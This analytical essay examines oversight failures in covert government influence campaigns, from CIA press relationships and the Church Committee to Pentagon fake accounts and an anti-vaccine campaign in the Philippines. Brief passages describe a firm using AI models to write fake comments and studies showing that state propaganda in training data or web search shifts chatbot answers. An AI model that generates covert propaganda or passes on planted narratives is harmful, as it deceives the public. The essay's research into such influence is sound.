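During the Cold War, members of Congress could have asked about covert propaganda at any time. Small subcommittees in each chamber oversaw the CIA, but the Church Committee found that the Senate Armed Services subcommittee met only 26 times between 1966 and 1975, and never in 1971. Senator Leverett Saltonstall had said in 1956 that CIA officials were willing to talk but that legislators like himself were reluctant. When the CIA's director offered in 1973 to brief John Stennis, the chairman of Senate Armed Services, on a major operation, Stennis replied, "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know," according to *Church Committee Created*, an official account of how the inquiry began.

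When CIA officials did brief the subcommittees, they grouped projects by country or type and left out the details. In Chile, for example, the 40 Committee, a group of senior officials from several departments who reviewed covert action, approved 33 projects between 1963 and 1974. Congress heard something about eight of them. The others included a $1.2 million authorisation in 1971, half of which was spent on buying radio stations and newspapers.

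The 40 Committee is also a discouraging precedent for the review board that Byman and colleagues want. Its members approved the purchase of newspapers in a democracy, and in 1970 President Nixon kept the full group out of a CIA attempt to stop Salvador Allende from becoming Chile's president. A board can restrain a president's subordinates, but not a president who is able to bypass it.

The CIA's work with the American press was similarly hard for outsiders to see. In early 1976 the agency had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of US media organisations. They belonged to a network, along with several hundred foreigners, that supplied intelligence and sometimes tried to influence opinion abroad. About half of the Americans received money, ranging from a salary to an occasional gift. The largest group was freelancers, occasional correspondents, propaganda writers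 and agents posing as employees of US publishers overseas. Nearly all of them knew they were dealing with the CIA, but few of the news organisations that used their work did.

The CIA approved these relationships under its own rules and tightened the rules after bad publicity. In 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded a national student organisation, and the agency responded by ending its publishing inside the United States. In November 1973 the *Washington Star-News* reported that CIA director William Colby had ordered a review of the agency's dealings with the media. Colby then told his officers to stop using staff of major American publications and to use freelancers as little as possible.

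On 11 February 1976 George Bush, the new CIA director, announced a stricter policy under which the agency would not enter "any paid or contractual relationship" with a correspondent accredited by a US news organisation. "Accredited" covered only people whom a news organisation had formally authorised to represent it, by contract or press credentials, so the ban did not apply to freelance writers or unaccredited Americans working for the media. The policy also expressly welcomed information that journalists volunteered. The CIA told the Church Committee that fewer than half of the 50 or so relationships would end.

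The policy therefore had the most effect where few relationships were left to end. The committee found only two remaining cases of paid undercover contacts on the staff of general-circulation news organisations, and the CIA was already ending both. The committee could not check the agency's account independently, because the CIA supplied summaries and withheld the names of the journalists and their employers. Anyone drafting a ban on hidden persuasion could learn from this episode, since one adjective in the policy allowed more than half of the relationships to continue.

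The public waited twenty years to learn that even the CIA's ban on using accredited journalists had exceptions. In 1996 the agency's director, John Deutch, told senators that it had granted waivers since 1976, but he would not describe any, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. He defended keeping the option for an "extreme threat to the Nation", as the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Use of Journalists for Intelligence Purposes* (2024) recounts. Congress then wrote the policy into law. The president or the director of national intelligence can waive it for a named individual by making a written determination and notifying the intelligence committees.

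The law also has a gap that matters for persuasion. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on using journalists as agents or assets* bars agencies from using accredited journalists "for the purposes of collecting intelligence", which does not cover planting a story. The CIA's own regulations more broadly rule out using accredited journalists for intelligence purposes, but the agency can revise them without asking Congress.

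### The Church inquiry and the committees that followed

The Senate began its inquiry only after press reports forced it to act. On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans on a massive scale. President Ford tried to limit the damage by appointing a commission led by his vice-president, then told visiting newspaper editors that he wanted to keep the investigation away from sensitive subjects such as assassination plots. By the end of January 1975 both chambers of Congress had set up their own investigations.

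Senator Frank Church's committee had fifteen months, a large staff and the public's attention, but it struggled to see the records. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents, traced how the White House reviewed the committee's requests. When Church asked the CIA for twenty special studies, officials marked eleven for refusal, including those on covert operations. Investigators could read some files only at the agency and often received an abstract instead of the document. The White House also approved a briefing on covert operations that would leave out techniques, times and places. The committee still learned far more than its predecessors, partly by bargaining for months. Inspectors without a scandal behind them would need a much clearer legal right to the files to do as well.

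Congress had meanwhile made its first attempt to compel notice of covert operations. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 required the president to find that each CIA covert operation was important to national security and to report it "in a timely fashion" to what became six committees. The Ford administration followed this rule in its secret intervention in Angola. It notified senior members of Congress in February 1975 that it would support one side in the civil war, and again as the programme grew into military aid.

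Senator Dick Clark objected in committee in November 1975, and several colleagues shared his concern. The administration authorised another $7 million later that month. Clark then bypassed the briefings by proposing an amendment to cut off the money, and Congress prohibited further covert military aid in Angola in January 1976, about a year after the first decision. The operation was mainly paramilitary rather than propaganda, but it is the clearest test of notification in the public record because officials gave every notice the law required. Notification did eventually allow legislators to stop the programme, but it also took a determined senator and a public vote.

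The Church Committee considered recommending a ban on all covert action but decided that the country should keep the option for extraordinary threats, according to the CIA's article *A Look Back The Church Committee Meets*. The committee's main legacy was permanent oversight. The Senate set up a standing intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Members of these committees have cleared staff, help set the intelligence budget and receive the president's findings, so they no longer depend on a chairman's friendship with the CIA's director. A 1980 law reduced the committees told about covert action to these two and made advance notice the norm.

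The reformers built this system around the intelligence agencies because those agencies had caused the scandal. The military later developed its own hidden influence work, and Congress directed the reports on that work to the defence committees instead.

### GCHQ's online unit

In February 2014 NBC News and The Intercept published presentations that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency's files. They described the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, a GCHQ unit that tried to disrupt and discredit its targets online. Its staff could push stories through social media, post material that appeared to come from someone else, or write a blog posing as an invented victim of the target. The slides dated from about 2010 to 2012, so the unit had worked in secret for at least four years. They show what GCHQ taught its staff and thought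 possible, but are weaker evidence of how often staff used these methods.

Before the leak, neither the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee nor the commissioners who then inspected GCHQ appear to have described the unit in public. GCHQ responded to the leak with its standard statement that its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that ministers, the commissioners and the committee rigorously oversaw it. The committee's large report on privacy the following year concentrated on interception and other intrusive powers, and did not cover online deception in comparable detail.

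This is the case most likely to mislead a critic of inspectors, because the public evidence doesn't show whether the commissioners examined the unit thoroughly and found nothing unlawful or never asked about it. Inspectors are supposed to read secret files on citizens' behalf. Citizens can rely on them to do this only if the inspectors publish at least that such a file exists and which rules they applied to it.

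### The accounts that Facebook found

The network that researchers exposed in August 2022 is the best-measured American case, and most of its posts drew little engagement. According to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), the average tweet in the data received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in the data from Twitter openly declared their connection to the US military. A few posts did much better, including two Facebook videos from invented Central Asian news outlets, one of them about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert, that drew hundreds of thousands of views.

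Pentagon officials had accepted the risks of concealment to reach large foreign audiences, and they mostly failed to reach them. The figures give some support to people who want governments to speak only under their own names, because they weaken the claim that hidden accounts are obviously more effective. However, likes and followers do not measure what readers came to believe, and a message could matter to a few important people without becoming popular.

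The researchers did not say who ran the accounts. That November, Meta (2022) linked them to "individuals associated with the US military". It had removed 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, and its automated systems had caught some of them before its investigation began. The operators had made detection easy, because accounts in three of the regional groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which real people rarely do.

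Pentagon officials had known of the problem for two years. Facebook and Twitter both contacted the department in 2020, according to Nakashima's September 2022 Washington Post article, *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations*. David Agranovich, who led Facebook's work against covert influence networks, warned Christopher Miller, the official responsible for influence policy, that adversaries could find the accounts as easily as Facebook had. One person summarised the message as "Guys, you got caught. That's a problem." Miller moved to another agency before acting, and the Trump administration then ran out of time.

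Agranovich tried again in 2021, this time with President Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber. White House officials raised their concerns with the Pentagon, where Colin Kahl ordered a review of psychological operations. A draft of the review concluded that policy, training and oversight needed tightening, and attributed false messages to poor supervision of contractors. Two officials told Nakashima that the department's leaders did little with the draft until the researchers published. Kahl then gave the commands until the following month to account for their operations, including whom they targeted, which tools they used and how well the operations worked.

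An internal review had therefore already found much of what was wrong. The review had not led the department to act, but the publicity from the researchers' report did. An inspector with a legal right to report to Congress might have had the same effect a year earlier, though one whose findings stayed inside the department probably would not have.

It is harder to say whether the December 2022 law, which requires notice to the defence committees within 48 hours after a new MISO plan starts, was a response to the report. The timing fits, since the U.S. Code dates the section to 23 December, four months after the report. But the House had already passed its version of that year's defence bill in July, and Chesney had pointed out the lack of a 48-hour rule in 2019. Ruben Gallego, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for special operations, called the measure "an oversight framework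 for information operations" in *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*, a record of the floor debate. He presented it alongside reforms on civilian harm and defence intelligence, as part of his subcommittee's ordinary work. The exposure may have helped the provision survive the final negotiations, but no public evidence shows that it led to the provision.

Some legislators thought the law required notifying too few people. In June 2023 Spanberger (2023), then a member of the House, drafted an amendment that would have also sent the notices to the foreign affairs and intelligence committees. The current rule names only the defence committees. Her change would have mattered for the military's worst known campaign, because the officials who argued against it were diplomats.

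### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, signed a secret order that gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. Previously, the military had needed approval from embassy officials to run psychological operations in a country at peace. The order let commanders bypass the State Department when the target was China or Russia. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how they used this authority.

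In spring 2020 China was offering masks and future vaccines to poorer countries, and some Chinese officials were suggesting that an American soldier had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington for permission to respond. At least six senior State Department officials objected on video calls, saying that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The Pentagon overrode them. Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, then posed as Filipinos online and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which later became the first vaccine available in the Philippines. "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective," a senior officer who took part told Reuters.

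Reporters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched what former officials had described, nearly all of them created in summer 2020. One typical post said in Tagalog that COVID and the vaccine came from China, so readers should not trust China. US Central Command ran a version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, which suggested that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and broke Islamic law. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine would be permissible even if it did.

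Nobody has shown how much harm the posts did. Reuters could not establish how many people saw them or whether anyone refused a vaccine and died as a result. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, in a country of 114 million. By June 2021 only 2.1 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier had already made many people wary. The campaign can be criticised without proof that it caused deaths, because its operators tried to frighten civilians in an allied country away from the main vaccine available to them during an epidemic.

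In summer 2020 Facebook warned the Pentagon that it had easily identified the accounts and that they were spreading misinformation about COVID. Military officials promised to stop the COVID messages and asked to keep accounts that they said were for counterterrorism, but the messages continued. Early in 2021 Facebook complained to the new president's National Security Council, whose staff were appalled, and that spring the council ordered the military to end all anti-vaccine messaging. Some posts continued through April, and other deceptive COVID messages continued into the summer. A Pentagon review late that year uncovered the operation and also found political messaging "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military aim, according to a senior defence official.

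Executive oversight stopped the campaign about a year after it began, mainly because a private company complained twice. The public still did not know about it. The researchers' 2022 report included some of the accounts but identified them only as pro-Western bots. The Washington Post also reported that year that Facebook had removed false personas that Central Command had used to spread accurate American health information about the origins of the virus. The public therefore learned about the most defensible part of the military's pandemic work almost two years before Reuters reported the vaccine messaging on 14 June 2024, four years after the campaign started.

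That day a Pentagon spokeswoman called the department's process for such operations "deliberate, methodical, and comprehensive", according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report*. The department's own audit had found that military leaders did not keep enough control over their contractors.

The only public hearing that clearly followed was in Manila, where the Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee examined the campaign on 25 June. Its chair, Imee Marcos, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical". Reuters' *US admits to spreading anti-Sinovac propaganda in Philippines during Covid-19* (2024) reports the American reply, which was in a document of the same date. The Pentagon admitted that it had sent Filipinos messages "questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", conceded "some missteps", and said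 the messages had ended in August 2021. It added that it "has vastly improved oversight and accountability of information operations" since 2022.

The admission was limited. Neither government released the document. A Pentagon spokesman, Pete Nguyen, confirmed that the department had distributed content about Sinovac, but said an initial review had found the US military not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted. He declined to say whether contractors had written them. If they had, his statement could be literally true even though the posts came from the Pentagon's programme.

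Some evidence supports the claim of improvement. The Pentagon withdrew the parts of Esper's order that let commanders bypass ambassadors, and it restricted psychological operations aimed at whole populations. Congress added the 48-hour rule. But the department made its changes through internal policy, which another secretary could reverse in secret, just as Esper had loosened the earlier rules. The audit also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue clandestine influence work, and DiResta found it advertising the newer Pentagon-linked sites in 2026.

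This case is the most relevant to the choice between fast approval and a review board. A commander who knew the region asked for the operation and the department approved it. The diplomats, who were best placed to see the danger, rightly objected before the campaign began but could not stop it. A board with a right of appeal to the president would at least have put their case to him. That might not have changed the outcome, since President Trump had authorised the CIA to run a secret campaign on Chinese social media in 2019. In 2020, section 1631 already required officials to brief Congress every quarter on clandestine information operations, but no public record shows whether they told the defence committees about this one.

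### STOIC

In the Israeli case, a foreign government's campaign targeted American legislators. From October 2023, STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, ran hundreds of fake accounts posing as North American residents. The firm used OpenAI's models to write comments about the war in Gaza and posted many of them under the posts of members of Congress, especially Black Democrats, urging support for Israel. The accounts also promoted three invented news sites. Israeli researchers who track disinformation had described the network by March 2024. In May, OpenAI closed the firm's accounts and Meta removed more than 500 of its Facebook profiles. In June, *The New York Times* reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the work. The ministry denied any involvement.

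Outsiders exposed the network and named the firm in well under a year, much faster than in the other cases. The comments were clumsy, and real users often replied that they were propaganda. The firm's use of a commercial AI service also added a new kind of observer, because OpenAI could see the firm's requests as well as the finished posts. Governments can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, as a military with secrets to protect probably would. An AI company can see who holds an account, but not necessarily who is paying for it. Reporters had to uncover the ministry's role, and Israel's parliament does not appear to have held a public inquiry afterwards.

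### Why legislators arrive late

Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for Senator Church during the inquiry, argues that legislators neglect routine checks on intelligence agencies until the press reports a scandal. He says they then investigate intensely, pass reforms and watch the agencies closely for a few years, before their attention fades and the cycle starts again.

The CIA's rules on the press fit this pattern well, since the agency tightened them after bad publicity in 1967, under press scrutiny in 1973, and again during the Senate inquiry. Kahl's unread review and sudden audit fit it too, although they show executive branch officials behaving as Johnson says legislators do. But some disclosures draw little reaction. *The New York Times* revealed the secret aid to Angola in September 1975, in the middle of a major intelligence scandal, and the Church Committee recorded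 little response from Congress or the public. The vaccine story was far worse than the 2022 network, yet it seems to have produced no comparable public inquiry in Washington. Johnson's theory predicts that oversight will increase after a scandal, but it also needs to explain which scandals have this effect. It may matter that Hersh's story concerned spying on Americans, while the Filipinos who read the vaccine posts could not vote for anyone in Congress.

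Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that legislators have little reason to become good at overseeing intelligence. Few voters care, few interest groups follow the subject, and members cannot take public credit for secret work. Expertise takes years to acquire and is of little use elsewhere, and term limits on the intelligence committees have forced members out as they were gaining it. Legislators also have weak control over spending, because the committees that know the programmes best don't have the final say on it.

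Zegart's argument explains Stennis better than any theory of scandal can. He had the power to learn about the operation but saw only trouble in using it. The argument also suggests why Facebook's engineers outperformed everyone in government, since finding fake accounts was their job and their employer had a commercial interest in removing them. It doesn't cover failure by people who had both motive and expertise, such as the diplomats in Southeast Asia, who lacked only authority. It also doesn't easily explain Senator Clark, who pursued Angola even though doing so gained him little from voters.

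If Johnson is right, a democracy needs a steady supply of disclosures, so protecting whistleblowers, reporters and outside researchers would do more than another notice. If Zegart is right, it should pay full-time inspectors to examine what legislators neglect. The military cases suggest that either remedy would fail unless somebody also had a duty to act on warnings. Miller, the White House and the Pentagon's leaders all received accurate warnings about the fake accounts, but the audit came two years after the first one.

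### The cases nobody hears about

Five exposed programmes cannot show how often oversight fails. When a committee member persuades a department to drop a bad plan, there is no programme for a reporter to find, and secrecy rules stop the member from disclosing what happened. The National Security Council ended the vaccine campaign in spring 2021, but both the campaign and the order to stop it might have stayed secret if Reuters had not investigated. Overseers may have stopped other programmes in the same way, so the public cases probably make oversight look worse than it is.

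The known cases may also leave out the best-hidden failures. Facebook caught the military's accounts because the operators were careless, and the audit of the contractor reached a similar conclusion. A more skilful team could have run an equally harmful campaign without being traced.

The figures for Chile avoid part of this problem, because the Church Committee counted projects from CIA records, whether or not the press had found them. Congress had heard about roughly a quarter of them. But the committee chose Chile because of a scandal, and the figure predates modern notice rules, so little can be inferred from it about oversight today. That would require a similar count, from government files, of what overseers knew, refused and changed. No government has published one for military influence operations.

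| Programme | Who approved it | Who knew | Who exposed it, and after how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA relationships with about 50 US journalists and media employees | CIA officials, under the agency's own rules | The CIA and most of the journalists; few of their news organisations | The press in stages from 1967, then the Church Committee in 1976; roughly two decades | A 1976 policy that ended fewer than half of the relationships; standing intelligence committees; a 1996 law with a waiver |
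| GCHQ's online deception unit | Not public; GCHQ said its work was properly authorised | GCHQ; how much its overseers knew is not public | Snowden, NBC News and The Intercept in 2014; at least four years | No detailed public account from British overseers |
| Fake pro-Western accounts linked to the US military | Not public | The military and its contractors; Facebook and Twitter by 2020; the White House by 2021 | Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2022; about five years | A Pentagon audit; a notice law four months later, with no proven link |
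| US military campaign against Chinese vaccines | The Pentagon, using Esper's 2019 order | Diplomats who objected; Facebook by summer 2020; the National Security Council by early 2021 | Reuters in 2024; about four years | The council had already ordered a halt in 2021; a Philippine Senate hearing; a partial admission; tighter internal rules |
| STOIC's AI-written comments to US lawmakers | Reportedly Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which denies it | STOIC; OpenAI and Meta by May 2024 | Israeli researchers, the two companies and *The New York Times* in 2024; five to eight months | Account removals; no known parliamentary inquiry |

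## Can persuasion aimed abroad be kept away from citizens at home?

Most democracies let officials try to influence foreign audiences in ways they may not use on their own citizens. France bars its forces from influence operations on French territory, and US law forbids the military to spend money on hidden campaigns designed to sway Americans. These rules may still fail to protect citizens, because messages written for foreigners can reach people at home, and a government can use a unit trained for foreign work to influence its own public.

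### Fallout before the internet

The Church Committee used the term "fallout" for propaganda that a country places abroad and that then reaches its own public. CIA officials expected it. In 1967 Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, ordered staff to stop publishing books and magazines inside the United States, but he wrote that fallout from the foreign publications they supported was "inevitable and consequently permissible". This reasoning is poor because, even if fallout is inevitable once an agency publishes, the agency can choose not to publish.

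By the end of 1967 the CIA had produced, subsidised or sponsored well over a thousand books, about a quarter of them in English. According to its records for that year, certain books about China circulated mainly in the United States, as a "prelude" to distribution abroad. A writer under contract to the CIA reviewed at least one of the agency's books in *The New York Times*. E. Howard Hunt, who had dealt with American publishers for the agency, told the Church Committee that books in English were a problem because many foreigners could not read them and the CIA had agreed with the British not to propagandise their people. The agency's project review board reasoned that the ultimate target was foreign, but Hunt doubted that much of the output had an effect abroad. His part in the Watergate burglary had damaged his credibility by then, but the agency's records on the China books support his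 account.

CIA propaganda reached American readers faster through news than through books. The CIA owned two news services in Europe, and more than 30 American newspapers subscribed to the larger one. During the agency's 1970 campaign against Salvador Allende in Chile, a cable summary described the coverage as good, listing the Latin American cities where the agency's material was being replayed and adding that items had also run in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

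In the most troubling case, members of Congress received a magazine that the CIA had secretly helped to fund while they were deciding how much aid to give South Vietnam. In 1974 and 1975 the CIA paid $170,000 a year towards the publications of a Vietnamese institution that it had helped to inspire. The Vietnamese embassy in Washington sent the institution's magazine to the office of every senator and representative, and the institution invited a group of congressmen to Vietnam and sponsored part of their trip. According to the CIA's records, the agency had not meant to influence the United States.

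William Colby, then the agency's director, had already adopted a rule that should have prevented this. In autumn 1973 he told staff to do nothing that risked influencing opinion at home, "either directly or indirectly". The rule was about as strict as it could be, but the money for the magazine continued for two more years. Nobody seems to have had the job of finding out who was reading it.

When the agency ran black propaganda, which appears to come from an unfriendly source, its staff were supposed to warn other intelligence officials if the results might mislead senior policymakers. But the committee found that no mechanism protected the public or Congress from this or any other kind of propaganda.

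The committee could show where the material appeared, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. It thought the danger was greatest where readers had few other sources. That makes the China books the most likely to have influenced readers, since hardly any Americans could visit the country in the 1960s.

### What American law forbids

The best-known barrier is the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which authorised the US government to inform foreign audiences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* explains that a second provision, the Zorinsky Amendment, also restricted the domestic release of material meant for those audiences. Until 2013, the amendment barred the US Information Agency, which ran overseas information work, from spending money to influence American opinion and from distributing its programmes in the United States. The distribution ban made less sense once anyone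 could visit a foreign-language broadcaster's website.

Congress relaxed the Smith-Mundt Act's limits on domestic distribution through the defence act for 2013. Since July 2013, the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), which oversees Voice of America, has been able to supply its programmes in broadcast quality to people in the United States who ask for them, according to USAGM's *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*. The ban on spending money to influence opinion in the United States remains, although critics sometimes describe the change as having legalised propaganda against Americans. The agency's guidelines (USAGM, 2019) also rule out anything that would appear to seek "to develop audiences within the United States", such as syndicating programmes through domestic outlets. Exposure alone no longer breaks the law, so officials may use any medium even if they know that Americans will see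 the result.

A better criticism is that the act covers little. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the restriction applies to the State Department and the broadcasting agency and to "no other department or agency". It would not have applied to the CIA's books or the Pentagon's fake accounts. The covert action statute separately bans the CIA from covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion, policies or media.

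The military equivalent dates from December 2022. Under 10 U.S.C. 398(c), the Defense Department may not spend money on a clandestine MISO operation that is "designed to influence" any of four things:

- a political process taking place in the United States
- the opinions of United States persons
- United States policies
- media that US entities produce for United States persons

The list is broad, and it protects Americans living abroad as well as those at home. But the prohibition depends entirely on the word "designed", which refers to the operators' purpose. It therefore bans an operation meant to reach even ten Americans but allows one that reaches a million by accident.

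Most of the Cold War cases would probably pass this test. FitzGerald could say that he foresaw fallout but did not want it. The Chile team could say that it aimed its stories at Latin America and that the *Post* chose on its own to run them. The China books are harder to defend, because the agency's records show that it expected most early readers to be American, but even there officials could answer that the "ultimate" target was foreign. Lawyers can prove purpose mainly from the planners' own records, and planners know how to word those records to pass the test.

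Congress sensibly chose a purpose test to separate accidental exposure from attacks on domestic politics. If an operation became unlawful whenever an American read its messages, the military could publish nothing online, and an enemy could shut down a campaign by reposting them to Americans. But the purpose test treats careless and careful operators alike, so a commander gains nothing legally by trying to keep a message away from Americans.

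Congress would not learn about careless operations either, because the notices and annual reports that the U.S. Code requires don't have to state who saw the messages. Both describe the "intended target audience", and the annual report adds the means of distribution. The secretary must tell the defence committees promptly, as far as practicable, when somebody leaks a clandestine operation, but has no matching duty when the operation's messages appear in an American newspaper.

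Automation weakens the test further. Suppose a commander approves a campaign for English speakers in the Philippines and tells the software to pursue whichever conversations get the most responses. If Americans respond most, the system may direct much of its messaging at them. A court might not find anyone who designed the operation to influence Americans.

### Shared platforms, translation and chatbots

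A former senior CIA official told the Church Committee that British intelligence in the nineteenth century could plant an outrageous story in a local paper and feel fairly confident that no one elsewhere would hear of it. By 1975 that confidence was no longer justified, because the Associated Press might pick up the story. Today a planted story can reach Americans without a wire service, because foreign and American readers often use the same websites.

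DiResta's study of the newer Pentagon-linked sites shows that the public cannot tell how many of the network's views on X came from the United States, because X's public counter does not break views down by country. The American share could be trivial, particularly if the advertiser bought promotion only in the Middle East and Latin America. X and the contractor could presumably find out what it was.

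Language differences used to help keep persuasion aimed abroad away from citizens at home. Posts in Tagalog stayed mostly among people who read it, although well over a million people in the United States speak it at home. The Pentagon was writing Tagalog posts about vaccines while Americans were also waiting for vaccines, and nobody seems to have checked how many Filipino Americans saw the posts. Automatic translation now removes much of the protection that language gave, since a reader may see a foreign post in English without asking for a translation. La Tilde, the site that a defence official reportedly attributed to SOCOM's southern branch, already publishes in English.

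Chatbots are a newer way for persuasion aimed abroad to reach citizens at home. They can pick up a government's text in training or through a web search while they answer. The best measurements concern Russia and China. Early in 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Russian network called Pravda, and the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found a rate of about 5 percent across four chatbots. They also found that the chatbots cited Pravda sites mostly on narrow questions that few reliable outlets had covered.

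Much of the gap between the two results comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was pushing, so its result shows how a chatbot behaves at its worst. Neither figure measures what an ordinary user sees in a week. Alyukov's explanation also fits the Church Committee's view that fallout does the most damage where other sources are scarce. A chatbot is much more likely to repeat propaganda about an obscure hospital project in Bogotá, the sort of subject Entorno Diario covered, than about the war in Ukraine.

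Persuasion aimed abroad may also reach citizens at home more slowly, through the text used to train language models. A team led by the sociologist Hannah Waight found a good deal of Chinese state media text in public training datasets. When they trained an open model further on such text, it gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions. Commercial models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English, which suggests that the effect may depend more on a user's language than on their country. If so, an American campaign in Spanish would have its greatest domestic effect on the more than 40 million people in the United States who speak Spanish at home.

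These studies did not measure American campaigns, so they show how such material could reach citizens at home but not how much of it does. The closest evidence is DiResta's review of Grok's replies, none of which named the American funder. A chatbot that summarised one of the network's articles would also remove the last clue to the funder, because the summary would not include the site's About page.

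### The March 2026 cable

Secretary of State Marco Rubio's cable telling embassies to campaign against foreign propaganda is a useful test of the legal line between persuasion abroad and at home, because it combines open diplomacy with hidden military influence work. Klonick (2026), in *The State Department’s X Directive and the End of Platform Independence*, lists the cable's five goals: to counter hostile messaging, widen access to information, expose what adversaries do, support sympathetic local voices, and tell "America's story". The cable called X an "innovative" tool for this work and told embassies to align their efforts with Military Information Support Operations (MISO).

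An embassy can pursue most of these goals under its own name. If the U.S. ambassador in Manila posts a rebuttal of a Chinese claim, anyone can see who is speaking. Americans can read it too, which does no harm and breaks no law. Working through local voices can be less open. An embassy that shares a Filipino journalist's article is practicing ordinary diplomacy, but paying the journalist to write it without telling readers is hidden influence, even if a publicly identified diplomat arranged it.

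It isn't obvious which rules would then apply. Section 398(c) covers clandestine MISO, so an embassy could try to avoid it by saying that it was running the project and the soldiers were only advising. Without a new MISO plan, the defence committees would get no notice within 48 hours. The covert action statute exempts traditional diplomatic activities as well as military ones, and officials could argue that working with local influencers is a traditional diplomatic activity. Smith-Mundt still forbids the State Department to spend money on influencing American opinion, but that ban also depends on purpose, and an influencer who posts in English may have a large American following.

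The cable also recommended Community Notes, the feature through which X users add context to other people's posts. Contributors write under aliases, and a published note appears to everyone who sees the post. If embassy staff or their recruits wrote notes on a viral post, Americans who saw it would take a government's view for the judgment of fellow users. No public evidence shows that any embassy has done this, and there is little evidence yet of how embassies have carried out the cable's instructions.

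Klonick regards the cable as the end of any real separation between X and the government's messaging. Her claim goes further than the cable, since recommending a platform is not the same as controlling its rankings. But her worry about a missing check is fair. The simplest check would be a State Department order requiring every paid partner to disclose the payment in the post itself, and barring military staff from working on an embassy campaign without a written record of who was responsible for it.

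### When the units turn inward

During the pandemic, three democracies used military information units at home. The public record mostly shows monitoring, although press accounts often describe all of this work as propaganda. Monitoring is a different wrong from propaganda and needs a different remedy.

Britain's 77th Brigade, created in 2015, produces and spreads media content against hostile states and extremists abroad. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published a whistleblower's claim that the brigade's soldiers had collected British citizens' tweets about COVID and passed them to the Cabinet Office. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, told the Commons that the brigade had used public posts to assess "UK disinformation trends" but was not meant to report opinions, according to Forces News' *Army 'monitoring of UK citizens' social media posts' to be investigated* (2023).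 He said he had ordered an internal ministry check on whether soldiers had followed his instructions.

Documents released in 2024 add detail. *Mission Creep*, by AOAV, a charity that campaigns against armed violence, quotes an order of 24 March 2020 that sent soldiers to "various UK-based locations" for six months, in civilian or military dress. The quoted passages prove that the brigade deployed at home for information work. They don't show what the soldiers did there, though AOAV reads the order as proof that the brigade tracked citizens. The passages are still hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's statement in 2022 that all of the work was "internationally focused". In a written answer, the ministry said the brigade had supported the culture department's work against disinformation.

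None of this shows that the brigade tried to persuade British people. No one appears to have stopped it, either. The order had an end date, and the Cabinet Office unit that the brigade helped has since closed.

On 8 April 2020, the command that runs Canada's military operations issued a directive for an information campaign at home, as part of the forces' pandemic response. *How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (Burke, 2026) summarises newspaper reporting that senior officers saw a chance to try out propaganda techniques and head off civil disobedience. Neither the government nor General Jonathan Vance, the chief of the defence staff, had asked for the campaign.

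Other officers questioned the ethics of the plan, and Vance, the country's most senior officer, ordered it shut down. *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* gives 2 May as the date his order took effect. Burke writes that Vance gave a verbal order in April, but that some activities continued for another six months, until he put the order in writing. The two accounts may describe different parts of the effort.

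Vance's headquarters had a retired major-general, Daniel Gosselin, review what went wrong. He found that staff at the operations command had a "palpable dismissive attitude" towards colleagues who raised concerns. One rear admiral had welcomed the pandemic as "a learning opportunity for all of us". Gosselin concluded that the thinking behind the plan was common at many levels of the command, not just among a few enthusiasts. VICE's *Conspiracy Theorists Are Salivating Over a Canadian Military Psy-Op Report* cites his review, which the military gave to VICE's reporters. The public accounts provide much stronger evidence of that thinking than of any message reaching Canadians.

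An internal report found that three military units broke the rules on gathering intelligence between March and July 2020. Members of one unit, the Precision Information Team in the Toronto area, had no intelligence background. The team had too few government laptops, so they searched social media from home on their own computers. They were supposed to measure opinion about the military's pandemic work but went on to follow the Black Lives Matter movement. Another team ignored an order not to use personal accounts and wrote more than 50 reports, some on political debate about COVID. CBC News waited more than four years for the internal report.

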